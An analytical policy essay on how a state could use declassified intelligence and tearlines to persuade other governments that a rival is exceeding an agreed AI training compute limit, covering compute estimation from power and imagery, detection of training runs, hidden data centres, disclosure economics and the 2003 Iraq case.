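# Declassified and Tearline Intelligence as a Means of Persuading Other States about AI Risks

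## What tearlines and declassification are, and why AI training raises the question

Governments keep secret most of the intelligence they collect on one another, but they sometimes have to release part of it to persuade someone else. Declassification removes the secrecy marking altogether, so anyone may publish the information. A tearline is the part of an intelligence report that gives the substance without revealing the source, so it can go to more readers, though they may still have to keep it secret. In both cases, the government is trying to protect its sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques it uses to obtain intelligence.

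Governments have released intelligence in this way in disputes over weapons and invasions, and they may do the same over AI. In a fictional case, several states have agreed that nobody will train an AI model with more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures the amount of computation used in training). State A suspects that a 300-megawatt data centre in State B is exceeding that limit. State A, the releasing state, wants other governments, the receiving states, to believe this and to act before the training ends. But any evidence that would convince a sceptical foreign minister may also show State B, the accused state, how State A found out.

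### How states collect intelligence and how they lose it

Human sources are people with access who agree to talk, such as an engineer at the data centre or an official who approved its budget. They can explain what a plan is for, which a photograph rarely shows. But few people have such access. If State A announces the exact size of the training run, and only six engineers ever saw that figure, State B has six suspects even if State A names no one.

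Intercepting phone calls, emails, and radio and satellite links is useful only while the people communicating trust the channel. In 1927, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons to justify breaking off Britain's relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then switched to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read.

Publishing imagery from satellites and aircraft does less harm to future collection, because every government knows that satellites pass overhead. But a published picture shows how much detail the camera can capture, and an expert may be able to work out from the angle and shadows which satellite took it and when. State B can then put a roof over its cooling plant or move equipment between passes.

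Computer intrusion means breaking into a network and copying what is there. The victim's security staff may need only one quoted document to work out which machine to examine. Once they find the way in, they close it, and they may then find the same intrusion tool in other networks.

Open sources are materials anyone can look up, such as building permits, job advertisements, company filings and commercial satellite images. State A has no informant to protect when it uses them, but State B can still stop publishing permits once it learns that foreign analysts read them.

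State B may also leave a discovered source, such as a tapped line, in place and use it to feed State A false information, which is worse for State A than hearing nothing.

### Five ways for a secret to reach new readers

People often use "declassified" loosely for any secret that has got out. But the ways a secret can get out differ in who may read the material, whether the source is still in the text, and whether the government will vouch for it. Suppose State A's intelligence service has a top-secret report that an engineer who schedules jobs at the site expects the current training run to exceed the limit.

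- Downgrading lowers the report's classification so that more people may read it, though it may stay secret. Once the engineer has left State B for good, the service might lower the report from top secret to secret, and analysts with only the lower clearance could then compare it with what they know about the site's power supply.
- Sanitizing rewrites the report so that it no longer reveals sources and methods. The new version might read: "State B is carrying out a training run above the agreed limit." The engineer has gone from the text. The sanitized version can still be secret, and often is.
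- Declassification removes the classification altogether. State A publishes a satellite picture of the site with a short statement, much as the United States made public what it knew of Russian plans before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It can do this for one picture or one sentence and keep the rest of the file closed.
- In an authorized briefing, an official with permission tells a chosen outsider what the intelligence shows. State A's ambassador sits down with an allied foreign minister, lets her read a page, and takes the page away again. The classification does not change.
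- Leaking is disclosure without permission. An analyst who thinks his government is doing too little hands the original report to a newspaper, engineer and all. The public can now read it, but it remains classified in law and State A's officials may refuse to confirm it.

Some disclosures fall between the last two. Officials sometimes pass secret material to reporters with a superior's quiet approval, and a foreign government reading the story has no sure way to tell this from a real leak.

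A tearline is a sanitized text, usually at a lower classification than the report it comes from. The agency withholds the most sensitive portions of the report so that the remainder can be "torn off" and shared, as *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* (Aftergood, 2012) explains. In the traditional layout, a line runs across the page and the shareable text appears below it. Congress mentioned tearlines by name in a 2004 intelligence reform law, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set common rules for American agencies in its 2012 *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. Aftergood notes that those rules do not explicitly extend to sharing with the public, so writing a tearline for an allied ministry is a different undertaking from issuing a public statement, even when the wording is nearly the same.

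### Why states might want to stop a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, usually over weeks or months on many chips. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) stresses that nobody can tell from the weights with any certainty how the model would act in a situation unlike its training. Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and by then the model exists as a file that somebody can copy or steal. A government that fears what a model might do therefore has a reason to step in before or during the run.

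The scale of the danger is disputed. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is among the more worried groups in the field, and their main concern is an AI capable enough to take power from humanity permanently. They add that a halt would also guard against lesser dangers, such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for designing biological weapons, so a government could support one without sharing their main fear. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made a more cautious statement in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This is far from a prediction of catastrophe, but it means that a government could face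 a model that nobody can show to be safe.

What should trigger a halt is a further question. One candidate is the model's ability. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants the American government to have the power to halt work on any model that has become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The other candidate is the amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They concede that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they set the limit low for that reason. The limit would also age, since better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same number of operations. (The limit in the fictional case is 500 times higher than their ban.)

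The choice matters greatly to a state that has to prove a breach from outside. Computation on this scale leaves traces because it needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips and a lot of electricity, while a model's ability may leave none until somebody uses it.

A halt also has to bind rivals at the same time, or the cautious party falls behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The Business Times reported that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With such short leads, one hidden training run could give a large advantage. A state would also benefit from slowing a rival with a false accusation, and other governments will know that when State A presents its claims.

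### Why the evidence would often be secret

State B cannot easily hide a 300-megawatt building, but it can hide what the chips inside are doing. Data centres spend much of their time running finished models for users, which the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would still permit, and the same chips can train a new model. Their plan for locating chips combines several methods, including supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and the work of intelligence agencies. Several of these could produce evidence fit to publish. To check what the chips are doing, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to the machines, at least at first.

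If State B keeps inspectors out, State A would probably have to rely on the engineer, an intercepted message between managers, or a log copied from the site's own network. These sources are easy to lose, and the last is also awkward to admit to, because State A's own diplomats may have condemned others for breaking into civilian companies' computers. So State A is likely to be least willing to show the evidence that could settle the matter.

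### Where matters stood in early December 2026

There was no binding international halt on AI training, nor any international limit of the kind State B breaks in the example. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. On 30 November, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown in stronger terms, and the heads of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that the eleven weeks in between had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement".

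In late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

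Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding does not cover AI training. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

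The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, the group of large economies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, under which independent experts would check how developers manage the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

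An agreed limit would make State A's task easier, because it would only have to show that the training run exceeds the limit. Without one, it would first have to convince other governments that the run is dangerous, and secret intelligence about a data centre does little to settle that.

### Three audiences

State A's allies are the easiest to reach. They have secure rooms and cleared officials, and some can check the claim against what their own satellites and agents report. An ally is persuaded when it joins a response by signing the joint statement, stopping chip exports, or backing a demand for inspection. Joining has downsides for the ally, so it will want to see much of the intelligence before it agrees.

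Uncommitted states are friendly with both sides or with neither. Many have no arrangement for receiving State A's secrets and little means of checking them, so they mostly see what State A publishes. But State A may need less from them. If a government privately thinks the accusation is probably true, and so abstains on a measure it would otherwise have voted against, it has been persuaded enough for State A's purposes, even if it never says so in public.

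The accused state already knows the truth about its own data centre, so all it can learn from a release is that somebody has seen it, and perhaps how. State A succeeds here if State B stops the run because it no longer expects to get away with it. State B could just as easily deny everything, hunt for the engineer and move the work elsewhere. Its partners, however, may not know what is going on. One that supplies chips or electricity could quietly withdraw its help while still defending State B in public.

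The accused government itself could learn something new in one case. Companies carry out most of the largest training runs, and a company, or a single ministry working with one, might exceed the limit without telling the country's leaders. Evidence sent privately to those leaders could then persuade them as it could any other audience, provided they believe State A over their own officials.

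## Taking stock of what can be known about a rival's AI training

To show that State B has broken the agreement, State A has to establish that the site is large, that it is full of AI chips, that most of them are training one model, and that the training run has passed the limit. Without an agreed limit, it would also need evidence of what the model can do. State A's analysts will probably have good evidence on some of these points and almost none on others, so they need to assess the evidence for each one separately.

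| Sign | What State A can learn | What stays open | How State A collects it | What publishing it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Location, stage of construction, approximate power use | Which chips are inside and what they are doing | Satellites, aircraft, building permits | Little if the picture is commercial; the camera's quality if it is not |
| Power supply | Upper limit on electricity use; with fast readings, perhaps whether training is under way | Total computation so far | Utility records, pictures of substations, a meter on the supply cable | Little from public records; the position of a secret meter |
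| Chip purchases and smuggling | Rough number and type of chips | Which building the chips went to | Sales and bank records, dealers who talk, tracked shipments | Which dealer, bank or route State A is watching |
| Network traffic | Whether several sites may be training a model together | Content, if State B encrypts it; traffic that never leaves the building | Taps on cables, intrusion into network equipment | The tapped line or machine |
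| Staff | Purpose and schedule, sometimes scale | Whether the person is truthful and knows the whole project | Informants, defectors, job advertisements | Possibly who the informant is |
| Internal documents | Planned size, dates, results so far | Whether the document is genuine and staff followed the plan | Insiders, computer intrusion | Which file State A has, and so who or what it came from |
| Test results | What the model did in the tests | Abilities that the tests missed | Insiders, computer intrusion | That one of the few people or machines with the scores is a source |
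| The model itself | What it can do when State A tests it | Abilities nobody has thought to test; the exact computation used | Theft of the weights, unless State B releases the model | That State A got into the best-guarded part of the project |

### Estimating size from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a large data centre needs a lot of outdoor equipment to remove it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public list of large AI data centres, estimates a site's power use by counting the cooling units and fans in satellite pictures. Epoch AI then uses that figure to estimate how much computing the site can do.

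One of its entries, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, covers a real site not much smaller than State B's. Epoch AI estimates 237 MW for the computing equipment and a capacity equal to 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. It based the estimate partly on satellite pictures and regulatory filings. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner but calls its guess about who uses the site "speculative".

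So State A might be able to estimate the size of State B's site reasonably well without secret intelligence, as long as State B leaves the cooling equipment visible. But it can't count on this everywhere. Epoch AI estimated that its data on AI chip clusters covered only 10–20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025, and described its coverage of Chinese companies as "particularly poor".

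Purchases are another source of evidence. Colossus, an xAI supercomputer that also needed about 300 MW, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Payments that large are hard to keep out of every record, although a buyer can split them up. The think tank CNAS (2025) studied how chips reach China despite American export controls and found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It also cites sellers who use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. One Chinese founder estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Evidence like this can show that chips are entering a country, but it rarely shows which building they end up in.

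Tracking AI shipments would help a state learn about a rival's AI training. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the United States has done this to see if shipments ended up in China. Because the tracking has been reported publicly, smugglers can now know to check for it.

### The arithmetic of the example site

Suppose State A's imagery analysts are right that the site draws 300 MW. Each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network equipment, and can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so analysts multiply the top speed by a utilization rate, here 40%.

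- Number of chips: 300,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 214,000.
- Computation per day: 214,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Time to reach the limit: 5 × 10^26 ÷ 7.4 × 10^24 ≈ 68 days.

Uncertainty about the power per chip adds little error. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) put 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* With that figure, the site would hold 200,000 chips and reach the limit after about 72 days instead of 68.

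Utilization matters much more. At 40% utilization, the total after 90 days is 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a clear breach. At 20%, it is 3.3 × 10^26, well within the limit. The two cases would look the same in a satellite picture. To prove a breach on day 90, State A would have to show that utilization averaged more than 30%, and that figure is in State B's own logs. Even inspectors with sensors inside the building might struggle to work it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the highest utilization a given job could reach as an unsolved research problem.

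The calculation also assumes that every chip worked on one model for all 90 days. If a third of them were serving users instead, the training run would have reached only 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. State B could also say that it used the site for a dozen separate training runs, each far below the limit. Imagery can't rule out either explanation.

### Telling training from other work

In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. When a data centre serves users, requests arrive at random, so power use has no such regular cycle.

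*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it would likely be difficult to classify a chip's work from measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state was trying to cheat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, using simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's power supply. The paper tests a program that tracks the rhythm of a training run's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm in 1% of cases.

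They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one, varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree, defeated the program. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of recording still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, it also took 93–267% more computation to get an equally good model. If the same held at State B's site, a 90-day run would take 174 to 330 days, and the extra computation would count towards the limit.

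All of this evidence comes from simulated power readings, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the program detects a regular cycle, so other kinds of work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. It also doesn't measure how much computation a run has used. Above all, the meter has to take at least two readings a second from the site's own power supply. Inspectors could install one openly if State B let them in. Otherwise, State A would need a hidden device on State B's power cables or access to the utility's instruments, and if it published the readings, State B would know to look for their source.

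Network traffic is a similar clue, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors use this difference to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that text could get out but training updates could not. An eavesdropper might notice the same difference in traffic between two data centres, even without reading it. But if all 214,000 chips are on one site, most of the exchange stays inside the building, where State A could see it only by breaking into the network.

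### Why size says little about what the model can do

If State A proves that the run used 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, it has proved a breach, but not that the model is dangerous. Computation only loosely predicts ability, and the relationship keeps changing. RAND found that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. If that pace continued, an ability that required 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the states signed their agreement would require about 6 × 10^25 two years later, which State B's site could perform in just over eight days.

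Some well-known models are already very small by this measure. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which State B's site could complete in roughly 13 hours. Satellite images of the site would look the same during those 13 hours as during any others.

A rival government can easily test a model once it is on sale, but has few ways to learn what it can do before then. In testimony to the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, Lohn (2026) cited Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that outsiders could not try at the time. He said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

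Fewer people probably know a model's abilities than know the size of its training run, and they are also a different group. Large runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta run on 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, State B's site would have one about every 14 minutes, so it would need technicians around the clock, and many of them could probably tell that one job was using most of the building. Perhaps a dozen people would see how the model scored on a test of, say, designing a pathogen. If State A says publicly that the run is very large, State B has hundreds of suspects, and the information could also have come from satellite images. If State A quotes the score, State B needs no more than a day to question everyone who saw it.

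States do have ways of reaching such material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a major power might recruit staff at every level of a project while its hackers attack the network and other specialists study the building's electromagnetic emissions. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, officials and data centre operators told researchers about an attack that stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. The Cipher Brief recounts the American indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing over 1,000 confidential files, including chip specifications and details of the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Such files would help a rival build its own system, but they wouldn't show what any particular model can do.

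Even the right document might not settle the question. Scher and Thiergart studied how cooperating countries could test each other's models. They found that it would be hard to ensure the testers had the right model, and they described the science of such tests as immature. State A would be worse off than those testers if it had only a stolen page of scores, because it couldn't rerun the tests or ask what had been left out.

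### Finding a site that State B has hidden

The example assumes that State A already knows where the data centre is. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100s) if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that large usually needs cooling towers or big water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a small building. At a tenth of that size, a site's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis used an image classifier, which recognized every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it.

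Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Many of the others probably belong to known companies too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. At the speed and utilization used in the example, a hidden site with 100,000 chips would pass the limit after about 145 days, while one with 10,000 would need four years. The largest sites in that range are therefore the serious worry, though they are also the hardest to hide. Smaller sites matter more each year because reaching a given ability takes less computation.

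Teague and colleagues considered the seabed as a hiding place. They found power and cooling manageable but maintenance very hard, and concluded that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another kind of industrial facility. Heat sensors would probably miss a running underwater site except in shallow, calm water. State A's best chance of spotting one would be during construction, when shipyards were building the pressure vessels and cable-laying ships were at work. Publishing a picture from that stage would also reveal little about State A's intelligence capabilities, because anyone can buy satellite images of a shipyard.

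The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes a lot of cooperation. In its scenario for an American-Chinese agreement, the two governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the chip makers' customer records, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group as estimating that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Even 1% of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would be about 202,000, nearly enough to fill State B's site.

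### What intelligence agencies can contribute

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to follow the chips from the factory onwards instead of "hoping to detect secret data centers". Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Improvements in distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model, may also let a cheating state spread a large training run over many small sites. They are more hopeful about whistleblower programmes and interviews, which they expect to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. But much of their plan depends on physical access, which a state acting from outside doesn't have.

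Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, describe six largely separate ways to check an agreement. Three use technology in or around the chips, and the other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, intelligence agencies could use informants, hacking and intercepted communications to help with every part of verification, from finding hidden data centres to checking what a known one is doing. They could also start without State B's permission. The scheme includes satellite pictures and open sources only as less robust supplements. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of intelligence work "unclear" and don't estimate how often it would detect cheating.

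*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that agencies searching for a secret AI project begin with the people and organizations most likely to take part, much as they have searched for secret weapons programmes. They could then look for unusual hiring or chip rentals in financial records, or run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers financial and purchasing records especially useful against a training run spread over many sites, because a buyer who splits one huge order into small ones behaves like a money launderer, and banks and police already know how to look for that. It concedes that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

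These methods may be enough to convince State A itself, but third parties have more trouble verifying national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues list among its drawbacks. If both sides have examined a power meter before inspectors install it, both have some reason to trust its readings. But if State A's evidence is what an engineer told its intelligence service, a foreign minister who can't meet the engineer has to take State A's word for it.

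## Anticipating why other states will doubt the evidence

Suppose State A trusts its engineer and tells an allied foreign minister that State B has broken the limit. She may think State A is lying or has made an honest mistake. She may suspect it is showing her only the evidence that helps its case. She may accept every fact but think State A is concluding too much from them. Or believing State A may do too much damage to her country's interests. State A needs to know which of these problems it faces before it risks a source. If the minister thinks the engineer is mistaken, for example, a second report from the same engineer won't change her mind.

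### What would answer each doubt

If the minister suspects State A is lying, its documents won't convince her, because an intelligence service willing to lie about a training run could also forge a log. She needs evidence State A couldn't have made up, such as testimony from a former technician whom her own officials find and interview. State A can also take a risk itself, for instance by opening its largest data centre to the inspection it demands of State B.

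An honest mistake is more likely when the evidence depends on one person. The engineer may have seen a plan that his managers later cut back, or he may be passing on what State B wants State A to hear. One way to test him is to ask for a prediction. If he says the run will stop for repairs from the 14th to the 16th, and commercial heat images show the cooling plant idle on those days, he probably knows the schedule, though he could still be wrong about utilization.

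State A can also mislead with genuine evidence by choosing which parts to show. Suppose its utilization figures for all 90 days average 25%, which puts the total at about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, within the limit. If State A shows the minister only the ten days above 40%, she will wrongly conclude that the limit was breached. An article in Columbia Gorge News argues that a government's files almost certainly contain a report supporting nearly any serious allegation, alongside later reporting that may discredit it. To address this doubt, State A could let the minister choose which days to see and show her any written dissent by its own analysts.

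State A could also be right about every fact but draw the wrong conclusion from them. For instance, a site big enough for one huge training run could also fit a dozen small ones. Dutta and Trueman (2002) studied a similar problem, in which company managers can prove a fact to investors but not what it implies for the company's value. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* points out that before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, nobody could deny that Russian troops were massing, but they might have been there to put pressure on diplomats. State A needs a fact that would be surprising if the innocent explanation were true, such as a log showing a single job running on nearly all the chips for 90 days.

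If the minister's country sells State B most of its cooling equipment, better evidence may not help. She might agree with State A in private but keep asking for more proof to put off a decision. State A can ask her in advance what evidence would be enough. If she can't name any, or asks for more once she has it, she and State A should probably discuss the sales her country would lose.

### Why a bare accusation conveys little

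Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a claim can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things.

A standard version of their model fits the example site. Suppose the training run is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP, and the minister wants her response to match the true size. State A wants her to respond as if the run were 1 × 10^26 FLOP larger than it is. If she believed its figures, State A would add 1 × 10^26 to each one. She would expect this and subtract the same amount, so State A would add more, and exact figures would be meaningless.

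A vaguer claim can still be informative. Here, State A can credibly convey at most whether the run is "small", meaning below 3 × 10^26, or "large", meaning above it. The minister responds to each word as if the run were the average size in that range, which is 1.5 × 10^26 for "small" and 6.5 × 10^26 for "large". State A then has no reason to call a run of 2 × 10^26 large, because the response would be stronger than even State A wants. But "large" covers sizes on both sides of the limit, so the minister still doesn't know if State B has broken the agreement. If State A wanted her to overestimate the run by 2.5 × 10^26 or more, she would learn nothing from its claims.

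MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a sender and receiver with the same interests can tell each other everything, while talk between parties with directly opposed interests is worthless. State A and its ally are somewhere between these extremes, and State A and an uncommitted state are closer to the second.

### Why "we must protect our sources" is hard to judge

Evidence works differently from talk if State A can hide it but can't falsify it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them. If the buyer knows he has the facts and could reveal them at no cost, she should assume that anything he withholds is very bad, so his best response is to reveal everything.

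To see why, suppose everyone knows State A has a file on the site, and the file's strength is scored from 0 to 100. If the minister assumed a withheld file was average, scoring 50, State A would show her any file that scored higher. She would then infer that a withheld file scored below 50, or 25 on average, so State A would also show any file above 25. The same reasoning repeats until State A would show any file except a worthless one.

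This reasoning fails when the minister can't be sure that State A has a file at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, applied this idea to managers who keep quiet about their company's prospects. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates it with a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. When a test goes badly he says nothing, and buyers can't tell him from a seller whose test was inconclusive. Silence is also less damning if disclosure has a known downside, which for an intelligence service is the possible loss of the source.

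Say State A makes ten accusations, five on strong evidence and five on weak. If it could always show strong evidence safely, it would do so five times, and the minister could infer that the evidence for the other five was weak. But suppose showing the evidence would expose a source in four of the strong cases. State A then says "we must protect our sources" nine times, four with strong evidence and five with weak. When the minister hears those words, there is a 44% chance that the evidence is strong, not much lower than the 50% she would have assumed anyway. State A can use the excuse to conceal weak evidence because it so often needs the same excuse when its evidence is strong.

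But the excuse doesn't cover commercial satellite pictures or an explanation of how State A estimated FLOP from megawatts, since sharing these would endanger nobody. If State A refuses to share even these, the minister has good reason to distrust its evidence.

People are often less suspicious than these models assume. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Some people even treat secrecy as a sign of quality. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. But their experiments concerned American foreign policy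 decisions, whereas a foreign ministry is judging another country's secrets and may have had decades of feedback on them.

### How far the evidence should move a receiving state

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the minister first thinks there is a 20% chance that State B has broken the limit, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She thinks State A would make the accusation with probability 0.9 if there had been a breach and 0.3 if there hadn't, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of about 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75).

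Her officials then find a former technician who has never met the engineer and says that one job filled the building for three months. The minister thinks that story is four times as likely if there was a breach as if there wasn't. The table also includes a government that trusts State A much less and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that State A would accuse State B even if there had been no breach.

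| Receiving state | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Accusation | 3 | 43% |
| Ally | Accusation and the technician | 3 × 4 | 75% |
| Ally | Accusation and an email from the same engineer | 3 × 1 | 43% |
| Distrustful state | Accusation | 0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1 | 22% |
| Distrustful state | Accusation and the technician | 1.1 × 4 | 53% |

The email adds no new evidence because the accusation already depended on what the engineer said. But the minister may not know that the engineer wrote it, and State A has a reason not to tell her, since linking the two items would help to identify him. If she doesn't know, she could count him twice and wrongly arrive at 75%. The accusation hardly changes the distrustful state's estimate, and nearly all the change comes from a witness that state can question itself.

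Even 75% confidence may be too low for the ally to act. If punishing an innocent State B would be four times as bad for her country as failing to punish a guilty one, the minister should wait until she is more than 80% sure. If it would be half as bad, she needs to be only about 33% sure. So State A may get further by asking for less, such as support for an inspection instead of a ban on chip exports.

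### When an accusation backfires

An accusation can also make people less likely to believe the claim. In the model in Chaudoin and Lim (2025), *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, each person keeps a rough count of how often the accuser has been right and wrong. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second. If a government remembers State A being right three times and wrong four times, the ratio is 0.75, and an accusation from State A lowers the government's belief that the claim is true from 20% to 16%.

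An experiment in October 2024 tested the idea on 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. All the participants read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group read nothing else, while the others also read that Russian leaders had been accused of war crimes, either by the United States or by the International Criminal Court (ICC), depending on the group. All then rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed such crimes.

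On average, the American accusation made people less likely to think Russia guilty. The drop was largest (4.4 points) among people who had leaned towards thinking Russia guilty but had little trust in the United States. Among people with more trust in the United States, the accusation had no clear effect, although the model predicts it should have persuaded them. The ICC's accusation made almost no difference overall. It raised the ratings by 2.8 points among people who trusted the court and had thought Russia less likely to be guilty, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points after its accusation, while trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 points after its own.

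These effects are small, and the participants saw only one sentence with no evidence behind it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the accuser's name alone, and provides little evidence of how people would react to declassified pictures or transcripts. The participants were also members of the public, without a ministry's analysts to advise them. Still, Chaudoin and Lim conclude that governments such as that of the United States would do better to send their message through an international organization. They suggest that people may assume a court has weighed the evidence before it speaks, but may not assume this of a government.

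### Iraq in 2003

On 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. He showed satellite pictures of bunkers that he said held chemical weapons, and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He assured the Council that all of it came from solid sources. The United States and its allies invaded six weeks later and found neither the stockpiles nor the laboratories.

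Powell seems to have believed what he said. The drawings came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted to making the story up. German intelligence handled him, and the Americans had almost no direct access to him. Powell told the Council that three other people supported the account, which should have been strong corroboration, but American military intelligence had already warned that one of them was a fabricator. Council members couldn't have known that from the presentation.

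The bunkers were real, but analysts had read too much into the pictures. They took a lorry parked outside for a decontamination vehicle, and they thought they saw more activity than usual at sites of this kind. An American presidential commission later found that some of the apparent increase may have come from satellites photographing the sites more often. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, had already told the Council on 14 February that the movements Powell had pointed to at one site could just as easily have been routine.

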